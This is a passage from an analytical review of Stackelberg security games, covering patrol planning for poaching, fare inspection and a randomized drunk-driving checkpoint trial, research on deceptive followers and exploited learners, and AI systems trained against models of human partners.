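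The planning part of PAWS also optimizes for detected attacks. In the version that Xu and colleagues describe, rangers earn one point for each attack they detect and nothing for preventing one. A square where patrols deter every poacher therefore scores zero, although deterrence is usually the point of committing to a policy.

Xu and colleagues also report that allowing for uncertainty increased the detection of snares by 30 percent on average, but this is a calculation and not a field result. Their planner values a square at

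g − β · g · ν,

where g is the predicted chance of a find, ν is the uncertainty of that prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how cautious the plan is. The researchers compared a plan that maximizes this formula with one that maximizes g alone, and used the cautious formula to score both. The cautious plan could not have lost. It also steers rangers away from squares with little data, so it may preserve the gaps in the records. Xu and colleagues note that a park could use the same uncertainty estimates in the opposite way, to choose where to collect data.

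The nearest thing to an estimate of deterrence comes from CAPTURE's weight on ranger coverage. A negative weight means that poachers are less likely to attack squares with more coverage. For one season and type of poaching, the fitted weights were:

| Year | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on coverage | −10.69 | −4.35 | −0.70 | −2.21 | −1.78 | −17.39 |

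Nguyen and colleagues call this the first real-world evidence that ranger patrols affect poachers' behavior. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its estimated size varies too much to be of much use to a planner. Ten percentage points of extra coverage cut the odds of an attack by about 7 percent with the 2011 weight and by about 82 percent with the 2014 weight. Each model trains on four years of records and shares three of those years with the next model, so a change this large probably reflects unstable estimates more than a change in poachers' behavior.

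The estimate also depends on the detection layer. In CAPTURE, finds rise in proportion to coverage if attacks stay the same. Xu and colleagues found that in some areas the predicted chance of a find levels off as patrols increase. If detection does level off, heavily patrolled squares will produce fewer finds than CAPTURE predicts, and the fitted model can account for the shortfall only by overstating how much patrols deter poachers. Rangers also choose where to patrol for reasons that may be related to poaching, so coverage and attacks could be correlated even if poachers ignored the patrols.

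None of these models can measure displacement, the movement of poachers from patrolled places to others. SUQR fixes the total number of attacks, so it assumes that every attack deterred at one target moves to another. CAPTURE treats each square separately and therefore assumes that extra patrols in one square never push poachers into the next. A defender who switches models would get a different answer about displacement without any new evidence. A park could measure displacement by varying patrols at random and counting snares in the surrounding area, but the tests in Uganda and Cambodia varied predicted risk, not the amount of patrolling.

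By 2019 the forecasts looked good enough to use more widely. Xu and colleagues planned to build PAWS into SMART, the record-keeping software that more than 800 protected areas in 55 countries used, so that parks could plan patrols from their own records.

### Fare inspection on the Los Angeles Metro

Some Los Angeles Metro stations have no ticket barriers, so officers from the Sheriff's Department check tickets on trains and platforms. Tambe and colleagues cite an estimate that fare evasion cost the system $5.6 million a year. With about 300,000 riders a day, that is roughly 5 cents per rider per day. TRUSTS (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems) schedules these patrols by solving a game in which the Sheriff's Department is the leader and riders are the followers. Riders observe the patrol probabilities and then decide whether to buy a ticket. The department tries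 to maximize total revenue from tickets and fines.

With a hypothetical $2 fare and $200 fine, a rider who cares only about money is predicted to buy a ticket when the chance of inspection is above 1 percent and evade when it is below. Whatever the rider pays goes to the transit system, so the game is zero-sum apart from the cost of patrols. Unlike in other security games, the system therefore loses nothing if indifferent riders choose to evade. At exactly 1 percent, it collects an average of $2 per rider whether everyone buys a ticket or nobody does.

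For the same reason, revenue is a poor measure of deterrence. A schedule can raise revenue by getting more riders to buy tickets or by catching more of those who don't, and only the first is deterrence. The model also predicts that riders switch abruptly from evading to paying at the 1 percent threshold. Real riders may pay out of honesty or embarrassment, or may know little about how often inspections happen.

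A more immediate problem was that a team that missed a train could no longer follow its patrol schedule. A schedule might tell the team to ride one train for four stops, inspect a platform, and then catch another train at a set time, which the team could miss if an officer stopped to write a citation. In *Game-Theoretic Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (2014), Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues replaced the fixed schedule with a policy that gives the team its next move from whatever place and time it has reached.

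Like the overrides in ARMOR, interruptions can change the policy followers see. If teams often fall behind, stations late in the schedule get less coverage than the leader computed, and regular riders may notice.

When Tambe and colleagues described TRUSTS in 2012, the Sheriff's Department was testing it by running patrols on its schedules and measuring the revenue they recovered. Such a trial can show whether officers can follow a schedule and how much money it brings in. To find out whether riders evade fares less, the department would also have to count evaders independently of where patrols go, and compare lines that use the new schedules with lines that don't.

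### A randomized crackdown in Rajasthan

The police in the Indian state of Rajasthan ran a trial that measured how drivers behaved as well as whom the police caught. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign against drunk driving in 2010 and 2011 that covered 223 police stations. The researchers randomly assigned 72 stations to rotating checkpoints, 75 to fixed checkpoints and 76 to a control group. The control stations received no special instructions or extra resources, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, which describes the larger 2011 round.

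Before the random assignment, each police chief ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. Stations with fixed checkpoints used the top-ranked road every time, on the best day of the week. Stations with rotating checkpoints moved among the three roads on random days. Both groups held one, two or three checkpoints a week, from 7 to 10 in the evening, for between one and three months, so the rotating stations spread about the same amount of enforcement over three roads instead of one.

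Drivers had almost no experience of such checks. Surveyors spent 925 nights at police stations in the control group and saw police set up a checkpoint on only seven. The surveyors found that stations in the program carried out about 63 percent of their assigned checkpoints. Police caught an average of 1.9 drunk drivers at each one.

#### The effect on accidents

Banerjee and colleagues counted accidents across the whole area that each police station covers, including roads that never had a checkpoint, so a crash still counted if a drunk driver had moved to another road there. The figures cover the crackdown and the 90 days after it.

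Rotating checkpoints reduced nighttime accidents by 35 percent and nighttime deaths by 36 percent, although the estimate for deaths is less certain (p = 0.08). With fixed checkpoints, accidents fell by about 8 percent and deaths by about 22 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives 17 and 25 percent as the reductions from rotation, but according to its tables those are the effects of all the checkpoints combined.

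The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was significant for accidents (p = 0.01) but not for deaths (p = 0.49). The trial also does not rule out a useful effect of fixed checkpoints, since the 95 percent confidence interval for accidents runs from a fall of about 31 percent to a rise of about 15 percent. The researchers registered the trial publicly only in August 2017, years after it ended, so the registration could not commit them to an analysis in advance.

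Daytime accidents did not change significantly, as one would expect when checkpoints are held in the evening. There was also no sign that accidents had moved to the areas of neighboring stations.

The trial also does not show why rotating checkpoints worked better. They covered three roads instead of one and came on random days instead of a regular day. Drivers may have responded to the wider coverage, the unpredictable timing, or both. A third group with checkpoints that rotated on a predictable schedule would have separated the two effects.

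#### Where the drivers went

The number of drunk drivers caught is further evidence that drivers learned. At fixed checkpoints, each additional checkpoint per week reduced the number caught per night by about 0.5, compared with an overall average of 1.3. The number caught per night also fell by about 0.1 with each week of the campaign. Neither decline appeared at rotating checkpoints.

In the week after the campaign, the researchers asked all stations, including the controls, to hold one more checkpoint on the second-ranked road. Stations that had rotated their checkpoints caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers there than the control stations. Stations with fixed checkpoints, which had never checked this road, caught 32 percent fewer than the controls, though this difference was not statistically significant. If drunk drivers had switched to this road to avoid the fixed checkpoints, these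 stations should have caught more than the controls.

To explain the pattern, Banerjee and colleagues modeled drivers' choices as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a person learns about an option only by trying it. Each night, a driver who has been drinking can take one of three roads or stay at home. The driver does not know whether the crackdown is still on, or how often the police check each road.

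The model represents a driver's belief about a road as if it came from a number of earlier nights, some with a checkpoint and some without. If a is the number with a checkpoint and n is the total, the believed chance of a checkpoint is a/n. Meeting another one changes it to

(a + 1) / (n + 1),

and an uneventful trip changes it to a/(n + 1).

The fitted values suggest that drivers started with weak beliefs about the first and third roads. They expected a checkpoint on the third road about 6 percent of the time during a crackdown, but one uneventful trip was enough to convince them that it was safe. For the second road they started at about 12 percent, and held that belief as strongly as if it came from eight nights' experience. Fixed checkpoints on the first road could therefore keep drivers off the second road for a while, even with no police there, but drivers soon returned to the third.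 Rotating checkpoints took away this way of avoiding the police.

Drivers also seem to have expected the crackdown to be short. The estimates imply that they saw a 21 percent chance of it ending each night, or about even odds that it would be over within three nights. Police officers said this matched earlier traffic campaigns, which usually had one or two checkpoints. Drivers who had met a checkpoint could therefore regain confidence just by waiting. At the fitted values, the expected loss from trying the second road falls to the size of the ordinary nightly variation in a driver's preferences after about 39 nights. Data from the final checkpoints also imply that the effect on that road lasted 39 days in stations with fixed checkpoints, although the researchers used those data to fit the model.

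The details of the model are less certain than the trial's results. The estimated cost of meeting a checkpoint is 72,130 units with a standard error of 63,014, so it is very uncertain. The model also assumes that drivers learn only from their own trips while drunk. If word were spreading, the number of drunk drivers caught might drop sharply in the three days after a checkpoint, but Banerjee and colleagues found no such drop. However, the number of passing vehicles fell by far more than drunk drivers could account for, so many sober drivers were also avoiding the checkpoints.

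#### How the best policy depends on what drivers know

Banerjee and colleagues used the model to search for the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints over up to 120 days. They compared drivers who hold the beliefs estimated at the start of the trial to drivers who have learned from long experience how the police run their campaigns.

| Drivers' beliefs | Announced in advance? | Best length | Share of checkpoints on the top-ranked road | Predicted fall in drunk driving |
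|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct | Yes | More than 22 days | Almost any, if every road has some | 100% |

The police have to show inexperienced drivers that they are checking every road. Drivers with correct beliefs already know that every road carries some risk, so the police need only a few checkpoints on minor roads and can use the rest to show as many people as possible that a crackdown has begun. A policy that exploits what followers do not yet know can therefore differ greatly from one designed for followers who understand it.

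The larger predicted effects also show the power of commitment, since the same 20 checkpoints deter far more drivers when people know the policy and believe that the police will stick to it. Banerjee and colleagues note that police could announce crackdowns and not carry them out, but expect that citizens would learn this too. The near-perfect results in the last two rows are predictions for drivers unlike any in the trial, and depend heavily on the very large and uncertain cost of meeting a checkpoint.

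### Why catches cannot measure deterrence

The Rajasthan results show that the number of offenders caught can be a misleading measure of how well patrols work. Accidents fell by a third with rotating checkpoints, but police kept catching drunk drivers at a steady rate, which could have been mistaken for failure. Fixed checkpoints caught fewer and fewer drunk drivers, as if they were deterring them, yet accidents barely fell. Someone with only the arrest records might therefore have chosen fixed checkpoints.

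PAWS and TRUSTS depend mainly on records of this kind. Ranger data can train a forecast, and a blinded field test can check whether the forecast identifies places with snares. Both describe how poachers behaved under the patrols of the time. The revenue test on the Metro tried a new policy, but it had no comparison group, so a change in revenue could also have come from more riders, more officers or a different season. Random assignment allowed Banerjee and colleagues to attribute the fall in accidents to the checkpoints, and accident reports gave them an outcome that did not depend on where the police had looked.

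A wildlife agency could use both features by randomly assigning some areas to patrols that follow the forecasts and others to the usual patrols, and then searching all of them with equal effort, as the Rajasthan police did in their final round of checkpoints. Searching the surrounding areas too would help detect displacement. The main obstacle is that a trial in a single park could easily miss a real effect, because snares are so unevenly distributed. In the eight-month test at Queen Elizabeth, one area supplied 12 of the 19 observations. A trial across many of the parks that already use SMART would have a better chance of detecting an effect.

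## Followers who exploit the leader's model

If a park plans its patrols from records of past poaching, poachers have a reason to consider what rangers will learn from their choices. A follower who understands this can accept a worse target now in return for a weaker patrol later. The response models in the earlier sections allow for careless or biased followers, but assume that they choose what appeals to them at the time.

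Since 2019, several groups of researchers have dropped that assumption. Their evidence is proofs and simulations, so it shows what a strategic follower could do but not how often people do it.

### Acting as if the payoffs were different

In imitative deception, a follower consistently acts as if its payoffs were different, so that a leader who learns from its responses commits to a policy that suits the follower. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), Gan, Guo and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 point and the attacker earns 3 points at A or 1 point at B. If it fails, both score 0.

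If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns these values and guards A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. Both targets are then worth 0.75 to the attacker, who breaks the tie in the defender's favor by attacking A, and the defender gets −0.25. If the attacker instead behaves as if A were worth only 1 point, the defender concludes that the two targets are equally attractive and guards each half of the time. Attacking A then earns the attacker 1.5, twice as much as before, and the defender gets −0.5.

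The attacker gives up some payoff by lying while the defender is still learning. If the defender tries coverage of 0.6 at A and 0.4 at B, A is really worth 1.2 to the attacker and B is worth 0.6, but the attacker has to choose B to keep up the pretense. The 0.6 it gives up is less than the 0.75 it gains from a single attack under the defender's final plan. Gan and colleagues leave losses during learning out of their analysis because they expect the defender to learn quickly and then keep the plan for a long time. They also assume that the attacker never drops the pretense, so the defender cannot distinguish it from an attacker who really has the false payoffs.

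The false payoffs in this example make the game zero-sum, so the defender plays the maximin policy. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games, if the attacker can imitate any payoffs, no lie serves it better than one that leads the defender to maximin. Nguyen and Xu (2019) prove the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*. Learning is then pointless for the defender, which could have computed the maximin policy from its own payoffs without observing any attacks.

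Nguyen and Xu explain why the attacker cannot do better. A defender who expects an attack on one target will move guards there from any guarded target where an attack would hurt less. The attacker can therefore only induce plans under which an attack on its chosen target hurts the defender no more than an attack on any other guarded target. Among those plans, the attacker wants the one with the least coverage at its chosen target, which lowers the defender's payoff there to the maximin value.

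The lie would help the attacker a great deal in the eight-gate game from the earlier sections. The maximin plan leaves gate 3 empty and gives the defender about −2.1 if any other gate is attacked. Coverage of gate 4 falls from 0.65 to 0.52, and an attack on it earns about 3.2 points instead of 1.5. The defender's payoff drops from a predicted −0.25 to −2.1. Even against the students in the laboratory, who had no reason to mislead anyone, the DOBSS plan earned about −1.5.

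An attacker gains nothing by lying about its payoffs in a zero-sum game, but in other games its gain depends on which payoffs it can plausibly imitate. Nguyen and Xu simulated random games with rewards from 1 to 10, in which the attacker could misstate each payoff only within a range of 1 or 2 points. Deception still helped the attacker and hurt the defender, and both effects grew when the range was wider or the attacker could lie about more targets.

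### Taking the power of commitment from the leader

Followers can gain even more in other Stackelberg games. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that the follower can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, and can efficiently find the outcome among these that is best for itself.

In one example, the follower chooses between a safe action, worth a fixed amount, and a risky one, which pays 1 point unless the leader plays its first action. The leader earns a point only if it plays its first action and the follower takes the risk. Suppose the safe action is worth 0.1. A leader that knows this plays its first action 90 percent of the time, the most it can without deterring the follower from taking the risk. The leader earns 0.9 on average and the follower 0.1. If the follower instead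 acts as if the safe action were worth 0.99, the leader can play its first action only 1 percent of the time, so the leader earns 0.01 and the follower 0.99. The factor by which the follower gains from this deception grows without limit as the safe action's true value approaches zero.

Nguyen and Xu describe a couple choosing between opera and basketball, who would both rather go together than apart. The leader prefers opera and commits to it, and the follower comes along, so the leader gets a payoff of 2 and the follower gets 1. But if the follower behaves as if it would go to basketball no matter what, it has in effect committed first. The leader's best commitment is then basketball, and the payoffs are reversed. The leader's usual advantage from commitment depends on knowing how the follower will respond, so a follower who controls that information can take the advantage.

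### Defenses and what they cost

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) proposes a defense in which the leader commits to a rule that assigns a policy to each set of payoffs it might learn. The follower then chooses which payoffs to imitate, knowing this rule.

Suppose the defender of A and B knows that the attacker values A at either 1 or 3. If it learns that the value is 3, it uses the usual plan. If it learns that the value is 1, it covers A 50 percent of the time and B only 49 percent, which makes B strictly better for an attacker who values A at 1. An attacker who values A at 3 but pretends to value it at 1 must then attack B and earns 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would earn by being honest. Against an attacker who really values the targets equally, the defender loses only 0.01 points more than it would with the usual plan.

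The defender loses more if the attacker might also value A at 2. The best plan against that attacker covers A two-thirds of the time, and an attacker who values A at 3 could earn one point by pretending to value it at 2. The defender can accept this and use the same plan for both, which lowers its payoff against the attacker with the higher value from −0.25 to −0.33. Or it can steer anyone who seems to value A at 2 toward B, which removes the reward for imitation but raises its loss against an attacker who really does value A at 2 from 0.33 to 0.67.

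Gan and colleagues developed a fast algorithm that finds the best rule for a security game when the defender has a list of possible attackers. For each attacker, it divides the defender's payoff by what the defender would have received if that attacker had been honest, and it chooses the rule that makes the smallest of these ratios as large as possible. Under this rule, every attacker on the list does best by being honest. Finding the best rule is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games, so there is probably no algorithm fast enough for all large cases.

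Gan and colleagues propose that a defender without a list choose at random which of the tied targets to steer the attacker toward, with higher odds for targets where an attack does less harm. In the example with A and B, an attacker who pretends to value both equally would have to attack B half of the time. The attacker would average 1 point instead of 1.5, which is still more than it would get by being honest.

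In simulated games with up to 100 possible attackers, a defender who ignored deception lost very little when the attackers were generated at random. The losses became large when one attacker's interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other attackers could profit by imitating it. The optimal rule recovered much of the loss. A defender may therefore be able to ignore deception if it can rule out an exactly opposed attacker, but in security that is often the most natural attacker to expect.

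### What mistakes reveal to an honest observer

Even if followers are honest, their choices may reveal little about their payoffs. When a perfect best responder chooses A over B, the leader learns only that A is better for the follower, not by how much. To find out, the leader has to keep changing its policy until the follower switches. In the worst case, the number of policies it must try grows exponentially with the size of the game.

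Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, show that a follower who makes mistakes can be easier to learn from. Under quantal response, the relative frequency of two choices reveals the difference in their value:

ln(q_A / q_B) = λ · (U_A − U_B).

Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which λ was 7.6 for payoffs between 0 and 1. At that value, a follower who chooses A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent must value A about 0.05 points more than B. To learn the follower's payoffs, a leader that can see these frequencies exactly needs to try only as many policies as it has actions, however many actions the follower has. If the leader sees only individual choices, the number of observations it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of leader actions times the number of follower actions.

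The extra information matters when a rare mistake by the follower would badly hurt the leader. In one of their examples, the follower gets 1 point from its better action and 0.9 from the other, whatever the leader does. Against a perfect best responder, the leader should play its second action, which earns it 1.1 points instead of 0.9. But if the follower chooses its worse action, the leader gets −99 from the second action and 100 from the first. At λ = 7.6 the follower makes this mistake about 32 percent of the time, so the leader averages about −31 with the second action and 32 with the first.

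Wu and colleagues assume that the leader knows λ, but this is not very restrictive, because the leader can predict choices from the product of λ and the payoffs without separating the two. The method also requires the follower to behave roughly as quantal response predicts, which is a more serious limitation. Their simulations suggest that the method tolerates some departures, but people in the laboratory often departed from the standard quantal model. The method also doesn't protect the leader against deception, since a follower could choose each option as often as it would if its payoffs were different.

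#### Unknown types and revised beliefs

The leader's task is harder if it faces a different kind of follower each time. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader that knows neither the followers' possible payoffs nor how common each type is. The followers are honest and perfectly rational. Even so, if the leader sees only their actions, its total loss in some small games grows exponentially with the number of digits needed to write down the payoffs. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, the loss can be on the order of 2^64.

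The proof uses a worst case in which the only useful policies lie in a tiny region and the leader gets no hint of where to look until it tries one of them. If the leader also learns each follower's type after the round, Bollini and colleagues have an algorithm whose total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. To use it in a park, rangers would have to find out what kind of poacher set each snare, which they can seldom do without an arrest or other evidence.

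More accurate beliefs do not always help a leader who revises its policy partway through. Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025), in *When the Correct Model Fails*, analyze a game that unfolds over time, such as a delivery robot's movement among pedestrians. The follower's intentions stay the same, but the leader receives a new estimate of them midway and plans again. They prove that a leader with wrong beliefs can do better over the whole game than one who knew the truth all along.

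This can happen because the best initial plan includes later actions whose only purpose is to influence the follower's earlier choices. A leader who replans after the follower has made those choices will drop these actions. Knowing the follower's true response guarantees the best result only if the leader sticks to its plan. If the leader replans, an error in its beliefs can happen to offset the damage. In their simulations of collision avoidance, wrong beliefs led to lower costs often enough to matter.

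### Followers who learn by simple rules

A leader can also exploit a follower who learns from experience. Many learning rules guarantee "no regret", meaning that in the long run the follower does about as well on average as it would have with the best single action in hindsight. The following game shows why this guarantee does not protect the follower. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
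|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader can earn at most 0 by committing to a fixed mixed strategy. To make the follower choose Right, the leader must play Up at least half the time, which cancels the gain from Down.

Now suppose the follower picks whichever action would have earned the most so far, starting with Left. The leader plays Up for 50 rounds, then Down for 50. During the first half, the follower plays Left and the leader earns nothing. After the switch, Left soon loses its lead, but Middle is still far behind because of its earlier losses. The follower therefore plays Right for about 45 rounds, and the leader earns 2 points in each. The leader averages about 0.9 points per round over the whole game, compared with 0 from the best commitment.

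The follower has no regret in the usual sense, because no single action would have earned more over the 100 rounds. But it would have earned about 45 more points if it had played Middle in every round where it played Right. A no-swap-regret rule guarantees that, in the long run, the follower could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader facing a no-swap-regret follower cannot average more in the long run than its one-shot commitment value. If the follower has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to impose this limit. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves conversely that for any learning rule without low swap regret, there is a game in which the leader beats its commitment value by an amount that grows in proportion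 to the number of rounds. The limit applies only to long-run averages, so it does not rule out a substantial gain in a short series.

A leader can guarantee itself roughly its commitment value against a single no-regret follower. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, if the leader plays its optimal commitment in every round, the follower faces a stable environment and learns to best respond. This guarantee can fail with several followers. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learning followers in which the leader earns strictly less than its commitment value.

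The best way to exploit a learner can be very hard to compute. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, consider followers who rarely choose actions whose past payoffs are well below those of the best action. The leader knows the payoffs and the learning rule exactly. Still, no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, can come within a small fixed loss per round of the best sequence of actions in every game, unless P = NP. In zero-sum games the problem is easy, because the leader gets close to the optimum by best responding to the follower's current probabilities in each round.

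This hardness gives followers little protection, since a leader can gain without finding the best sequence. In the game above, one change from Up to Down was enough. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a similar strategy against followers who learn only from the actions they try. The leader first makes one action rewarding, then switches to a policy under which that action is good for the leader but no longer the follower's best choice. The paper proves that this benefits the leader in a specific class of games, but does not claim that it does so in all games.

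### The price of betting on a model

A leader who exploits a predicted weakness usually exposes itself to followers who don't have it. Researchers on computer poker made this trade-off explicit. In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced the restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything. In a zero-sum game, the player then maximizes

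p · (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) · (worst-case payoff).

At p = 0 this gives the maximin policy, and at p = 1 it gives the best response to the model.

Suppose a defender has one guard for two equally valuable targets and loses 1 point if an attack succeeds. Past data suggest that 60 percent of attacks go to target A.

| Coverage of A | Average loss if the model is right | Worst-case loss |
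|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

For each point the defender saves against the modeled attacker, it could lose five more against a different one, so moving the guard toward A is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the attacker fits the model, is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. This tradeoff varies between games and is often better in large ones. In two-player Texas Hold'em, Johanson and colleagues computed strategies that still exploited a suspected weakness but were much harder to exploit than a best response to the model.

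p has to reflect both the quality of the data and the chance that the opponent will change behavior. An attacker who knows that the defender fits such a model could deliberately attack A often, then switch to B. Gan and colleagues exclude this switch because it would reveal the deception, but an attacker planning one last, large attack would not mind being found out.

### What real followers would have to do

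To deceive optimally, an attacker has to know the defender's payoffs as well as its own, and understand how the defender turns observed attacks into a plan. It must then work out which false preferences would lead the defender to the plan the attacker wants, and act on them consistently. In the laboratory, people often failed at the simpler task of finding the best gate, even when the screen showed all the numbers. Cruder deception takes less skill, since a poacher only has to realize that rangers go where they find snares, and leave a few in a place he doesn't care about.

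The attacker must also expect later gains that make up for what it loses by misleading the defender. This is possible for a smuggling organization that uses the same border for years, but not for a terrorist group planning a single attack. Subjects in the five-round poaching game changed their choices after success or failure, but reacting to past results doesn't require this kind of planning.

Coordination is a further obstacle when the defender learns from many people at once. Suppose 40 independent attackers face the defender of A and B, and the defender's plan shifts in proportion to the share of them who lie. One liar gives up 0.6 points in a learning round like the one above but gains only about 0.02 points per later attack, because the other 39 are not lying. The liar would need more than 30 later attacks to regain the points lost in one round, while the others would benefit without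 giving up any. A gang leader who decides where everyone sets snares would not have this problem.

In a park, rangers also have to find the false evidence for it to affect the model. If they find only one snare in ten, a poacher needs to plant about ten decoys to add one misleading record, and that record may hardly change a model fitted to years of data.

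## Studies of AI systems trained on models of people

Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, needs far more practice than people can supply, so researchers often train AI systems with simulated people. They fit a response model, optimize a policy against it, and then test the policy with real people, much as Yang and colleagues did with security games. In the terms of those games, the AI system is the leader and the people it interacts with are the followers. Most of these followers are not attackers, and some have exactly the same goal as the leader.

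### Partners in a kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points.

Shared payoffs make a follower's mistake more dangerous than in a zero-sum game. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system that plans for a perfect opponent scores 3 points if the opponent plays perfectly and 7 if the opponent errs. When the system plans for a perfect partner who shares its payoff, it scores 8 points if the partner plays perfectly but only 1 if the partner errs.

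The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one neural network to imitate the players using half of the recordings, and a second using the other half. Some systems practiced with the first imitation, while others trained by self-play, practicing with copies of themselves. The second imitation served as a test partner. The self-play systems did very well with their own copies but much worse with the test partner. The systems that had practiced with an imitation of people did better with the test partner than the self-play systems did.

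Sixty people then played, each with one type of system. The system trained on the human model scored significantly higher than the alternatives (p ≤ 0.01), although its lead was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn to work around a rigid partner, which the human model could not do. In one kitchen, the self-play system always took the same route to the serving counter, even when someone stood in the way, so people learned to move. The system had in effect committed first, but both cooks lost time when they collided.

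Relying on a human model could also hurt performance. A planning program that computed nearly optimal moves against one imitation of human play got stuck in loops when it played with the other.

#### Practice with many partners

Carroll and colleagues also considered that the imitation of human play might have helped only because it plays more erratically than a trained system, which exposed its partner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work gives it some support.

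Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play systems and saved each one at the start, middle and end of its training. A new system then practiced with all 96 versions. In games with 114 people, it delivered significantly more soup than a system trained on a human model (p < 0.001), and people preferred it. When the new system practiced only with the fully trained versions, its average deliveries with an imitation of a human player fell from 10.6 to 4.7.

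Like the robust methods for security games, this approach prepares for many responses without estimating how likely each one is. But the human model it outperformed was built from only five recorded games per kitchen, and half of that data was used for the test partner, so a better human model might have outperformed this approach.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such imitations with the original recordings and found that the imitations did not cover the full range of ways people divided the cooking and serving. Testing with an imitation therefore can't fully replace testing with people.

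Carroll and colleagues had also wondered whether self-play would work better if one system had to learn many kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tested this on automatically generated kitchens and found that people cooperated better with the resulting system than with one trained on varied partners in a single kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game is a poor test of coordination, because systems fail mainly when they reach situations they never encountered in self-play.

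Most recently, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of variety in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a system with many partners in many kitchens and had it predict what would happen next, which requires predicting the partner's move. In two kitchens it had not trained in, it scored significantly higher with 73 people than five competing systems did. None of its practice partners came from human data. It still uses a response model, which it adjusts to each partner during the game, and its internal signals carry information about the partner's skill.

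In a test with 40 participants, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that AI systems generally scored lower when partnered with people than with other AI systems, and attributed this to differences in the participants' experience.

In these experiments, as in security games, designers optimize a policy before followers respond to it. But there is no conflict of interest, and the players do not know the policy in advance. The experiments show how much damage an error in the response model can do, but not what happens when a follower wants to exploit that error.

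### A planner for a shared pool

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which four players depend on a shared pool of 200 units. In each round, a planner allocates units to the players, who decide how many to return. Returned units grow by 40 percent, but the pool can never exceed 200, and the game ends if it is empty. Each player can gain by keeping everything in a given round, but the group needs returns to keep the game going.

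The researchers first tried simple rules that combine equal shares with shares in proportion to what each player returned in the last round:

allocation = w · (equal share) + (1 − w) · (proportional share).

Under equal shares (w = 1), only 5 percent of the groups still had all four players active after 40 rounds. Under proportional shares (w = 0), 60 percent of the games were still going, but none had all four players active, because a player who returns nothing receives nothing and can't return anything later.

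The researchers recorded several hundred games under rules with different values of w and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then trained a planner on these simulated players to maximize the group's total earnings. With 40 new groups of real people, the planner produced significantly higher earnings than any of the simple rules (p ≤ 0.001), and less inequality than proportional shares. It learned to cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then to bring them back with a generous offer.

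It was less successful at keeping all four players active to the end. The published percentages imply that this happened in about 36 percent of its groups, compared with 30 percent under an even mixture of the two rules.

The results with people closely matched those with the simulated players. One likely reason is that the response model was trained on recordings of people reacting to many different rules. Kar and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their first models of poachers to responses to a single plan.

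The simulated players also predicted the effect of a rule that nobody had tried. Koster and colleagues studied the planner's behavior and wrote a simple formula to approximate it, in which w depends on the pool size R:

w = (R/200)^22.

Equal shares make up about 10 percent of the allocation when the pool holds 180 units, about 32 percent at 190 units, and all of it when the pool is full. The simulation predicted that this rule would do about as well as the trained planner, and with real groups the two did not differ significantly in total earnings.

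The researchers then refitted the simulated players with data from 453 more groups and trained a second planner. It earned slightly more than the formula (p < 0.05) but produced more inequality. People clearly preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand. If followers can leave, a leader would have to count that preference as part of the policy's value.

Experience did not help people defeat the second planner. In another experiment, where people played three games in a row, group earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under proportional shares.

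Like a defender, the planner fixes a policy that each player must take as given, and each player has some reason to exploit it. But the planner's payoff is the players' total earnings, so no player benefits from the planner's failure as such. An attacker who learns a policy looks for its weaknesses, while these players could learn that returning more would earn them more.

### Steering people's choices

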